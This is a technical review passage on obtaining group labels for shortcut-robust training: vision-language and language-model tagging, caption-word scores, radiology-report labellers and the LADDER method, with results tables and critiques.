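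The next table compares sources of group labels on ViT-L/14, using the same training method and settings for each. The inferred labels replace the true ones in both the training and validation sets. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 43.2 | 82.9 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 58.4 | 23.9 | 90.8 |
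| First classifier's mistakes | 63.2 | 55.6 | 91.6 |
| Clusters | 47.8 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| CLIP tags | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| True labels | 87.1 | 88.3 | 92.3 |

On Waterbirds, CLIP's tags achieve 98% of the gain that true labels make over ordinary prompt tuning, even though the tags are wrong for more than a quarter of one group. On CelebA, the tags add about 64 points over ordinary prompt tuning but only 5.5 points over CLIP before any training, because ordinary prompt tuning made CLIP much worse. On MetaShift, the methods give nearly the same results. Clusters that were right for only 13.3% of one group led to the same result as true labels, so good accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the tags are good.

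Ghosal and Li found a larger loss on Waterbirds when they used CLIP's tags for group DRO on a fully retrained network. Worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with the tags and 90.7% with true labels. On CelebA the figures were 87.8% and 88.7%. They also trained a small tagger on human labels for 5% of the validation set and got 87.5% on both datasets. CLIP's tags therefore worked about as well as those from a tagger trained on 60 labeled images for Waterbirds and 988 for CelebA. A developer could realistically label 60 images by hand instead, provided that they include enough examples of each background. Training on the tag probabilities instead of fixed tags improved both CLIP results.

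Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the attribute's name in advance and can't correct a shortcut that the vision-language model doesn't recognise or that is hard to describe in words.

### Removing the tagged attribute from the features

FairerCLIP uses the same kind of tags without forming weighted groups. Dehdashtian and colleagues learn new versions of CLIP's image and text features that depend as strongly as possible on the class and as little as possible on the tagged attribute, while keeping the features of matching images and texts close together.

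If the class labels are missing too, CLIP predicts both the class and the attribute at the start. FairerCLIP predicts the class again after every update, which raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 86.1%. It never updates the attribute tags, because each update removes information about the attribute from the features, which would make later predictions worse. Any mistakes in the initial attribute tags therefore remain.

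Using ViT-L/14 features, true class labels and CLIP's attribute tags, FairerCLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA. An ordinary linear classifier on the same features reached 65.4% and 30.4%. Without class labels, FairerCLIP reached 78.1% and 86.1%. Dehdashtian and colleagues tuned the method using true group labels in the validation set, so these results required some human annotation, unlike those for debiased prompt tuning.

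### Groups from caption words

Zheng and colleagues don't ask anyone to name the attribute. They keep every word from the captions and measure how much a first classifier's accuracy depends on it. For class $c$ and word $a$, the spuriousness score is

$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh\left|\log\frac{M(c, a)}{M(c, \bar{a})}\right|$$

Here $M(c, a)$ is the accuracy on training images of class $c$ whose captions contain the word $a$, and $M(c, \bar{a})$ is the accuracy on the other images of that class. If the classifier recognises 50% of waterbirds with "forest" in the caption and 90% of the rest, the score is 0.53. Equal accuracies give zero, so the score is informative only if the first classifier still makes mistakes on the training images. Networks trained for long enough often make none.

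Each image then gets a list of scores, one for every word in its caption, and a clustering algorithm divides the images into three clusters. The classifier learns to predict both the class and the cluster from batches with equal numbers of images from each cluster within a class. Zheng and colleagues repeat the scoring and clustering as training continues, in case the classifier picks up a new shortcut. They call the method Learning beyond Classes (LBC). The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

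| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 | 45.7 |
| LBC, no group labels | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 81.2 ± 1.5 |
| LBC, true group labels for validation | 88.1 ± 1.4 | 87.4 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The words with the highest scores help explain why LBC did better on Waterbirds. For landbirds they include "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach", and for waterbirds "forest", "tree" and "branch". For blond people they include "apple", "flag" and "blow dryer", but no word for a man is among the top ten. The clusters may still capture gender indirectly, and the good result with validation labels suggests that some trained models relied less on gender. Without those labels, though, LBC was worse at choosing such a model.

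Replacing the scores with a record of which caption words occur lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and dropping the balanced batches within each class lowered it more. Accuracy also varied with the form of the score, from 79.2% to 87.3% across six versions. The reported method uses the best version, so a developer with a new dataset may not see the same benefit.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined whether larger vision-language models depend less on shortcuts. They tested 194 public models of the same general type as CLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images from ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars without further training. In UrbanCars, the class is the type of car, and the two spurious attributes are the background and an added object such as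 a traffic light or a cow.

The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a higher value on one measure always goes with a higher value on the other.

| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models in this collection often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one family, accuracy went from 78.4% to 38.4% and then to 73.6% as size increased. Because the results are so mixed and the comparisons reuse the same models, they are only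 weak evidence that size lowers worst-group accuracy, but they do show that a larger model doesn't reliably improve it.

Training data seem to matter more than model size. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different sets of models. Using 80 prompt templates instead of the original ones also raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19.

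None of this measures how well the models would tag a spurious attribute. Sarridis and colleagues asked models for the type of car when the background could mislead them. Tagging reverses the task, because the model has to identify the background and the car could mislead it. A model that relies on backgrounds to classify cars must be able to detect those backgrounds, so it could tag them well despite classifying cars poorly. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the larger CLIP network tagged slightly better on all three datasets, but they compared only two networks, which also had different architectures, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

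On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images in which the background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The same may be true of taggers. If so, a larger model would help least on minority images, where the class and the attribute conflict. A developer choosing between taggers should therefore compare them on hand-checked images from the small groups rather than by size or ImageNet accuracy.

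## Language models as annotators of spurious attributes in text datasets

A developer needs a vision-language model or a person to tag the backgrounds of photographs. In text datasets, a few lines of code are sometimes enough to tag an attribute, and a language model helps only when the attribute depends on what the words mean in context.

### Attributes that a word list can settle

In MultiNLI, a hypothesis has the negation attribute if it contains any of four words, so searching for those words reproduces the true group labels, and a language model can at best match that accuracy.

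Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured how far language models fall short on such tasks. They wrote ten simple rules, such as whether a text has more than two commas, and asked three language models whether each rule held for 99 texts. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with a program's.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or punctuation mark | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
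| Combined or negated conditions | 84.8 | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Whole words versus parts of words | 96.0 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| Counting | 99.0 | 90.9 | 80.3 |
| All ten rules | 93.9 | 86.4 | 79.3 |

Even the small error rates in the first row matter for a rare group. MultiNLI has 1,521 entailments with negation and about 67,000 without. If a tagger found all 1,521 but also marked 0.5% of the others as having negation, the inferred group would be 82% pure. At an error rate of 3%, it would be 43% pure.

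Code written by a language model labels text consistently, but it can implement the wrong definition. For Ravuru and Srivastava, GPT-4o wrote a rule that detects negation by looking for 21 words, including "not" and "isn't". Based on their figures, the rule matches about 20% of hypotheses, 53% of which are contradictions. The benchmark's four negation words match only 7% of hypotheses, about 76% of which are contradictions. The rule is case-sensitive and splits text only at spaces, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence and "nothing" before a full stop.

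### Attributes that need reading

Word lists work less well for identities. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, built a lexicon of more than 15,000 identity terms, and they point out that "black" can be a colour or a race. Their lexicon also omits phrases that only imply an identity, such as "same-sex marriage". Topic and style are even harder to capture, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their rules can't express them.

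*Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that learns to associate food with positive reviews. The classifier may then misread a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive, even if that phrase never occurred in training. A word list compiled from the training set would miss the phrase, but a language model can recognise it as food.

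### From misclassified texts to groups

The developer first needs a candidate attribute. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), by Zhong and colleagues, introduces a method that takes two sets of texts, $D_0$ and $D_1$, and searches for a sentence $s$ that is true more often in the second:

$$P_{x \sim D_1}[s \text{ is true of } x] > P_{x \sim D_0}[s \text{ is true of } x]$$

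One of their example descriptions is "is military-related". To describe a classifier's failures, a developer could use the misclassified texts as $D_1$ and the correctly classified ones as $D_0$. Both sets should come from the same class, since otherwise the description may be of the class rather than the failures.

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two language models in a loop to refine descriptions of a classifier's errors. In its user tests, people interpreted the errors over 25% more effectively from these descriptions than from clusters of examples. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, instead search for word patterns that separate wrong predictions from right ones. A program can match these patterns directly, while a description such as "is military-related" needs a tagger that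 can interpret the text.

The next step is to write an annotation prompt, and its definitions can change the tags considerably. Klu and Sethi told their human annotators to mark "woman" as a gender term but not "she", whereas "She crossed the road" counts as a mention of a woman under the guidelines in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024). Klu and Sethi also excluded places of worship and the names of religious figures.

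Suppose a dataset contains this invented comment, which crowdworkers have labelled toxic: "Muslims in my town repainted the black railings by the mosque, and the idiots on the council fined them." A prompt based on Klu and Sethi's definitions might read:

> Does the comment below refer to Muslims? Answer yes if it names Muslims or Islam, or uses an insult for Muslims. A place of worship or a person's name is not enough. Ignore whether the comment is friendly or hostile. Quote the words that support your answer.

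The correct answer is yes, with "Muslims" as the evidence. The answer would be no for a comment that mentioned only the mosque, although many readers would disagree. The answer to a similar prompt about Black people should be no here, because "black" describes the railings. A plain word search would have tagged both identities. The correct tag and the class label together place the comment in the group of toxic comments that mention Muslims.

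Asking about each identity separately is probably safer than asking about several at once, because the models handled combined conditions so badly. But doing this for all eight identities would take about 2.2 million answers for the 269,038 training comments in CivilComments. The developer can get a probability from each answer by comparing the scores that the language model assigns to "Yes" and "No", as *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions* (2024) does for toxicity and similar targets.

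For the coarse version of CivilComments, the developer merges the eight tags into one that is positive if any of them is, so their false positives add up. If each tag is wrongly positive for 1% of comments and the errors are independent, the merged tag is wrongly positive for 7.7% of the comments that mention no identity. Once the groups are assigned, retraining works as it does for images.

### Concepts tagged by ChatGPT

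Zhou and colleagues carried out most of this procedure with GPT-3.5. They asked it which concepts appeared in reviews of shoes, films and restaurants, and took the most frequent ones that shouldn't affect the sentiment, such as "music" in film reviews. They then had GPT-3.5 tag every review, using a prompt with five worked examples. They ran this step twice and kept only the tags that were the same in both runs. This removes unstable answers, but not mistakes that GPT-3.5 makes consistently.

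GPT-3.5's tags for one concept, "service", were checked against existing human labels on restaurant reviews. The tags matched the labels 90.4% of the time, and the average agreement among five human annotators was 92.9%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first measures accuracy against a settled label and the second measures agreement between individuals. "Service" is also an easy concept to recognise in a restaurant review.

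To measure how far a classifier relies on a concept $c$, Zhou and colleagues compute

$$\text{Bias}(c) = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the accuracy on reviews of that class with the concept, minus the accuracy on those without it. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of positive reviews that mention music and 90% of other positive reviews, but 85% of negative reviews that mention music and 92% of other negative ones. The bias is then 5 − (−7) = 12 points. Average accuracy can hide this, because the gain in one class offsets the loss in the other. For "music", the real bias was 12.1 points, while accuracy with and without the concept differed by less than three.

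Zhou and colleagues then retrained DistilBERT, a small language model, on three altered versions of the data. In the first, they removed reviews until the classes were balanced among reviews with the concept. In the second, they balanced the classes by having GPT-3.5 insert the concept into other reviews. In the third, which served as a control, they masked the ten words most closely associated with each concept. The table gives averages over eight concepts, calculated from their results.

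| Training data | Size of bias, points | Accuracy on reviews with the concept, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 79.2 |
| Balanced by removing reviews | 3.4 | 79.4 |
| Balanced with generated reviews | 2.7 | 80.4 |
| Associated words masked | 4.4 | 79.6 |

Masking barely helped, which suggests that the classifier had learned something broader than ten words. Removing reviews, the closest of the three methods to subsampling by group, reduced the bias by less than a third. The bias increased for two of the eight concepts.

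Zhou and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy. For all eight concepts, GPT-3.5 also tagged the test reviews, so a systematic tagging mistake could affect both the retraining and the score.

### Agreement on identity mentions

CivilComments includes human identity labels, so a language model's labels can be checked against them directly. No published study appears to report such a test for the dataset's eight identities, but Klu and Sethi measured how well people agree with each other and with a word-matching program.

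Klu and Sethi had at least five annotators mark the identity terms in each of 337 comments and assign them to one of three broad categories. Agreement was 0.40 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. It rose to 0.76 when the annotators could see the terms that a program had already found, though some of that rise may come from people accepting the same suggestions. The comments are also harder than average, because Klu and Sethi chose ones on which different versions of their program performed differently.

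Before this test with annotators, they compared the program with the dataset's own labels, keeping only identities that more than half of the original raters had marked. Matching the lexicon's main terms in any grammatical form gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.1%. The person filter in the table keeps an ambiguous term only if it modifies a word for a person, as in "black man".

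| | Matching: wrongly tagged / missed | With person filter: wrongly tagged / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Race, nationality or ethnicity | 4,079 / 32 | 2,764 / 586 |
| Religion | 197 / 1,298 | 164 / 1,571 |
| Gender or sexuality | 2,270 / 103 | 2,214 / 240 |

Race, nationality and ethnicity had the lowest scores, mostly because the program tagged too much. Some of these apparent errors may be differences in definition, since the lexicon includes many nationalities. Klu and Sethi also noticed mistakes in the human labels. For religion, the program mostly missed mentions, possibly because the original raters counted words such as "church", which the lexicon's definition excludes.

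The filter removed about a third of the wrong race tags, but it missed 554 more real mentions. A language model might avoid this trade-off by reading the whole sentence, although Klu and Sethi didn't test one.

The best evidence comparing language models with human annotators on tasks like this comes from other texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats the annotation for 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowdworkers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and they disagreed most on the texts that people also disagreed about. Clearer definitions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. If these findings hold for identity mentions, a developer could have two language models tag the comments and check by hand the ones they tag differently.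 The developer would still miss mistakes that both models make.

### Retraining on rules written by GPT-4o

No published study appears to have used a language model to read and tag every training text and then reported worst-group accuracy after reweighting or group DRO. In the closest experiment, by Ravuru and Srivastava, GPT-4o writes rules and a program applies them.

Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o batches of comments without their class labels, and it proposed 1,695 patterns, each with code to detect it. They removed duplicates and faulty code, tested whether each pattern predicted a class, repeated the test on held-out comments, and kept the ten best. To check whether the classifier relied on a pattern, they used GPT-4o to rewrite comments without it while trying to preserve their meaning. A pattern passed if the classifier's predicted probability of toxicity fell.

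Six of the ten rules contain identity terms, which together cover every benchmark identity except "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava combined each rule with the class to form groups, sampled equally from them, and retrained the last layer of BERT, a language model often used for classification. The table shows percentage accuracy over the 16 benchmark groups and on average for several sources of rules.

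| Source of rules | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Words most associated with a class | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| Such words, after statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, without tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o, with tests | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

GPT-4o's proposals were therefore little better than a word count until Ravuru and Srivastava filtered them. They compare the final 71.8% with a published result of 70.1% for last-layer retraining on human group labels, and conclude that the rules can replace those labels. Since they didn't run the human-label version themselves, the difference may come from training and tuning. The 71.8% comes from the better of two sets of rules; the other reached 70.7%.

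Perhaps half of the gain from GPT-4o's rules has nothing to do with identity. The ten words in the second row of the table were all insults that named no identity, yet groups based on them raised worst-group accuracy by nearly six points. Class balancing may explain this, because equal-sized groups also balance the two classes, and Idrissi and colleagues gained about six points on CivilComments from that alone.

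One of GPT-4o's rules matches words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing these words changed the classifier's predictions more than removing any other pattern. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly argue that words like "terrible" in film reviews express the sentiment itself and aren't a shortcut. Balancing the classes among comments with insults could teach the classifier to ignore real evidence of toxicity.

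Another training method combines the main classifier with one that sees only the rules. With this method, GPT-4o's rules scored 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the insult words. For all eight identities, the classifier retrained with GPT-4o's rules wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments but missed more toxic ones.

### When the annotator shares the classifier's shortcut

A language model may have learned the same association between identity and toxicity as the classifier it is meant to correct. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, correctly flagged 87 texts as hate speech against gay people and wrongly flagged 508. The harmless texts included "I'm glad I'm gay". Perspective isn't a general language model, but *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) finds related problems in language models.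 Their false alarms about toxicity varied by topic and were most strongly associated with politics. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the more advanced models in the study, had sharper stereotypes.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to tag concepts in reviews and to classify the reviews' sentiment. When it classified shoe reviews, its bias for "style" was 11.6 points, the same as DistilBERT's, even though the examples in its prompt were balanced. Its bias for "music" in film reviews was 6.4 points, about half of DistilBERT's. Some of the measured bias may come from tagging errors that depend on sentiment.

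The identity tags can still be correct despite this. A model that rates a comment as too toxic because it contains the word "gay" has detected the word, so it can still correctly tag the comment as mentioning gay people. The risk is greater if the prompt asks whether a comment "targets" an identity, or if the mention is only implied, because the model might then find identities more readily in hostile comments than in friendly ones.

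Suppose 2,000 toxic and 8,000 non-toxic comments refer to gay people, and the tagger finds all of the toxic ones but only 5,000 of the others. Then 29% of the tagged comments are toxic, compared with 20% of all comments that refer to gay people. The 3,000 missed comments are grouped with the many non-toxic comments that mention no identity, and reweighting gives each comment in that group little weight. If the classifier wrongly flags comments like these as toxic, retraining therefore puts little weight on the examples most needed to correct it.

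A shortcut shared by the language model and the classifier can also interfere before any tagging. Given classifier errors that include harmless comments about gay people, the language model may treat the classifier's predictions as correct and the human labels as wrong. It would then attribute the errors to labelling mistakes instead of to the identity mentioned.

As with images, a developer can compare the tagger's error rates for the two classes on a hand-checked sample. They can also rewrite a few hostile comments in a friendly tone, keeping the reference to the identity, and see whether the tag changes.

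## Radiology reports as a source of group labels

A hospital X-ray usually comes with a radiologist's report, so a developer may not need a captioning model to describe the image. The report can mention details that a class label such as "pneumothorax" leaves out, such as a tube or the severity or location of a disease. A developer could derive group labels from these details if radiologists record them consistently and software can extract them reliably.

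### Patients with and without a chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for classes that contain distinct subsets the labels don't record. Its main example is pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. The drain is a spurious attribute because it predicts the label but is a sign of treatment, which a patient may not have had yet.

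They examined a public network trained on ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then marked which pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The network's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, whereas a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without, although this measure also depends on how many patients each group contains.

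The gap doesn't prove that the network looks for drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected better results on images with drains partly because these were more common and had more accurate labels. When they clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's features, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% in a cluster with many. On MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure hardly separated the known subsets. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

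Some hidden groups involve no shortcut. For example, a hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a group defined by a property of the fracture itself.

Finding and labelling the drains took a radiologist's time. Hospital metadata often can't replace that work, because the fields needed to define groups may be incomplete or missing (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). Reports contain more detail, and *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) describes a language model that extracts the presence, probability, location and severity of findings from them. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) extends an earlier set of 13 findings to 76 by training a smaller model on a language model's labels.

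### Rules, trained labellers and language models

The widely used CheXpert labeller applies hand-written rules to a report. It searches for phrases associated with 14 observations, such as pneumothorax, fracture and support devices, then uses the grammar of the sentence to mark each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. If it finds no mention of an observation, it labels that observation "blank".

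In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) used these rules to train a better labeller. They trained a BERT model first on the rules' labels for 190,460 reports, then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. To vary the wording, they added copies of the radiologist-labelled reports that had been machine-translated into German and back.

CheXbert corrects some typical mistakes of the rules. For example, the rules marked the fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", but a model trained only on the rules' labels got this right. That model also recognised "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertainty and handled misspellings, so a trained labeller can generalise beyond the rules that produced its training data.

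More recent comparisons add generative language models. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (2025), Abdullah and Kim fine-tuned a small Qwen model and tested it on the same 687 reports as Smit and colleagues. *Is Open-Source There Yet?* (2024) tests GPT-4 on 500 reports from one institution. *Who labels best?* (2026) uses 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The table gives F1 scores.

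| | Rules | Trained labeller | Language model | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | 0.743 | 0.798 | – | 0.805 |
| Abdullah and Kim | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.901 | – |
| *Is Open-Source There Yet?* | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.975 | – |
| *Who labels best?* | 0.81 | – | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. CheXbert's scores on the same reports differ by more than 0.1 between the first two rows, so the two papers must calculate F1 differently. Rule-based labelling scores lowest in each row. Language models vary, and they aren't always better than a trained labeller. In *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, from 2025, six language models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on pneumothorax, compared with 0.96 for a fine-tuned BERT model.

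*Who labels best?* also reports an F1 of 0.99 for a hybrid that sends a report to a language model only where the rules fail. That figure is probably inflated, because the reference answers for the fields that the rules could process came from automatic matching, and the hybrid keeps the rules' answers for the same fields.

Rare findings and cautious wording are still hard to label. In *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), a challenge that includes many rare findings, GPT-4o's labels had a precision of 78.6% on 406 hand-labelled samples, compared with 71.1% for rule-based labels. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* reports that GPT-4o was at least 98.1% accurate on X-ray reports for the collarbone, elbow and thumb, but found only some of the uncertain cases.

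The attribute can also be harder to extract than the class. Counting only positive and negative labels, Abdullah and Kim's model scored 0.951 on pneumothorax but 0.791 on support devices, and the rules scored 0.947 and 0.707. Even a perfect "support devices" label would be too broad, because it includes pacemakers and catheters as well as drains. A developer would need a labeller for drains, and one that only looks for the word would also tag patients whose reports mention a drain's removal. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* gives a similar example, "removal of a tracheal tube", which newer models more reliably recognise as meaning that the tube is absent.

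### Why "not mentioned" doesn't mean "absent"

These scores measure how well a label matches the report's text. A labeller can extract every statement correctly and still give the image the wrong tag, because radiologists don't write down everything they see. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, point out that omitting a finding doesn't necessarily create a contradiction in the text, so detecting the omission requires evidence from the image.

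Radiologists may leave a finding out of a report because it doesn't matter for the patient's care. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the labelling errors in MURA, where each examination is labelled normal or abnormal. The "abnormal" label was missing for 40% of cases with degenerative joint disease and 15% of those with metal hardware, but for only 8% of those with fractures.

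Radiology reports may leave out what the patient's doctors already know. A follow-up report that reads "no change since yesterday" could describe an X-ray with a drain that only yesterday's report mentions. A report may also mention a drain that has since been removed. For example, one sentence in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports, describes an earlier pneumothorax and the placement of two chest tubes, but that sentence alone doesn't establish whether the tubes are still there.

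Suppose a share $p$ of pneumothorax patients have a drain, radiologists mention a drain with probability $m$ when there is one, and they never mention one that is absent. Among the reports that don't mention a drain, the share of patients who have one is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients have drains, the same proportion as in ChestX-ray14, and that radiologists omit drains as often as the MURA labels missed hardware. Then 120 of the 800 patients with drains have reports that don't mention them. If the developer reads "not mentioned" as "absent", the inferred "no drain" group contains these 120 patients and the 200 without drains, so 37.5% of the group has a drain. Even if radiologists mention 95% of drains, the share is 17%.

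Using only explicit statements doesn't solve the problem, because radiologists have little reason to write that a patient has no drain unless someone has just removed it. A group built from such statements might be labeled correctly, but it would contain recently treated patients and hardly any of the untreated patients the classifier misses.

In this setting, the class labels can be wrong for the same reason, whereas a tagging mistake on Waterbirds never changes the class. The pneumothorax labels in ChestX-ray14 were also extracted from reports, with an older set of rules, and later studies found them less accurate than first reported. If a report contains only "no change", a patient with a treated pneumothorax could be placed in the group with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain.

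Checking the tagged cases won't reveal these omissions. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* identified several patient subgroups by searching reports for keywords. Clinicians reviewed 150 studies for each set of keywords and found that the matches were usually right, but the paper acknowledges that the search may have missed patients. Keyword searches couldn't identify patients with sternotomy wires, which hold the breastbone together after surgery. Estimating how many group members a search misses requires looking at images whose reports don't mention the attribute.

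### LADDER

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using reports only to find a description, and it tags the images directly. It starts with an ordinarily trained classifier. A linear projection $\pi$ maps the classifier's features $\Phi(x)$ into the embedding space of a model that compares images with text. That model is CLIP for everyday photographs, CXR-CLIP for chest X-rays and Mammo-CLIP for mammograms.

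For each class, LADDER takes the average position of the correctly classified images and subtracts that of the misclassified ones:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{correct}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{wrong}\right]$$

It then takes the sentences closest to $\Delta$ from a collection of texts, 100 for medical images and 200 for photographs. These sentences describe what the successes have and the failures lack. This suits pneumothorax well, because reports on treated patients often mention the drain, while reports on untreated patients seldom mention its absence. B2T builds its keywords from the failures, so it would need a keyword for the missing drain.

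GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and lists attributes on which the classifier may rely. The prompt names the task and the type of image but no suspected attribute. For each hypothesis $H$, GPT-4o also writes five test sentences, such as "A bird perched in a dense bamboo forest". LADDER averages their text vectors to get $\bar{t}_H$ and scores every image:

$$s_H(x) = \pi(\Phi(x)) \cdot \bar{t}_H$$

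LADDER treats low-scoring images as a group on which the classifier fails if the classifier's error rate on them is at least ten percentage points higher than its error rate on the whole class.

To correct the classifier, LADDER converts each score into a probability and tags an image as having the attribute if the probability exceeds 0.5. It uses these tags to build a balanced dataset from held-out validation images and retrains the last layer on it. This produces a separate last layer for each hypothesis. LADDER classifies a new image with the layer whose hypothesis has the highest score for that image.

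This last step may apply the wrong correction to some patients. An X-ray without a drain should score low on the drain hypothesis, so a layer balanced for some other attribute is likely to classify it. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

For ChestX-ray14, the sentences come from MIMIC-CXR, so they describe other patients. The reports only have to mention drains often enough for GPT-4o to identify the pattern, and an omission in one patient's report can't give that patient the wrong tag. For mammograms, the text comes from templates instead of real reports. Researchers wrote the templates with a radiologist and filled them in with labelled attributes, such as "there is calcification in the right breast". Calcification is one of a short list of attributes in these templates, so it is easier to find than an attribute in ordinary reports.

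### Results on medical images and photographs

LADDER identified chest tubes as the attribute for pneumothorax. According to LADDER's tags, the classifier recognised about 98% of pneumothoraces with tubes and 31% of those without. With the tube labels used for evaluation, accuracy on untreated patients, those without tubes, was 60.3%. The tags may exaggerate the gap because they depend on the classifier's features. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax, its features may also place the image far from a sentence about pneumothorax with a tube, so the image could be tagged as having no tube even if one is present.

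The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. RSNA and VinDr are mammogram datasets. The task is to detect cancer or suspicious abnormalities, and the supposed shortcut is calcification.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | ChestX-ray14 | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.5 | 87.2 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 87.1 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
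| Last-layer retraining, true groups | 88.2 | 87.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| LADDER | 91.4 | 88.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.5 |

Ghosh and colleagues report improvements as percentages of the earlier result, so the 21.1% gain over last-layer retraining on VinDr, for example, is 14.4 percentage points.

On the medical datasets, unlike on the others, "worst-group accuracy" covers only patients who have the disease but not the attribute, such as pneumothorax patients without a drain. A classifier can raise this figure by predicting disease more often, which also causes more false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, and LADDER's average AUC was slightly lower than that of ordinary training on all three datasets: 86.8% against 87.4% on ChestX-ray14, 85.3% against 86.5% on RSNA and 86.2% against 86.9% on VinDr. Part of the improvement in worst-group accuracy may therefore come from a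 lower threshold. Accuracy on healthy patients with and without the attribute would help settle this.

The medical results in the table all have a spread of 0.0, which is hard to reconcile with three separate training runs. The RSNA test set is also small. It holds a tenth of the data, so it includes only about 49 of the 486 patients with cancer. If each patient counts once, an accuracy of 76% measured on 49 patients has a standard error of about six points, which is larger than LADDER's 4.1-point lead over group DRO.

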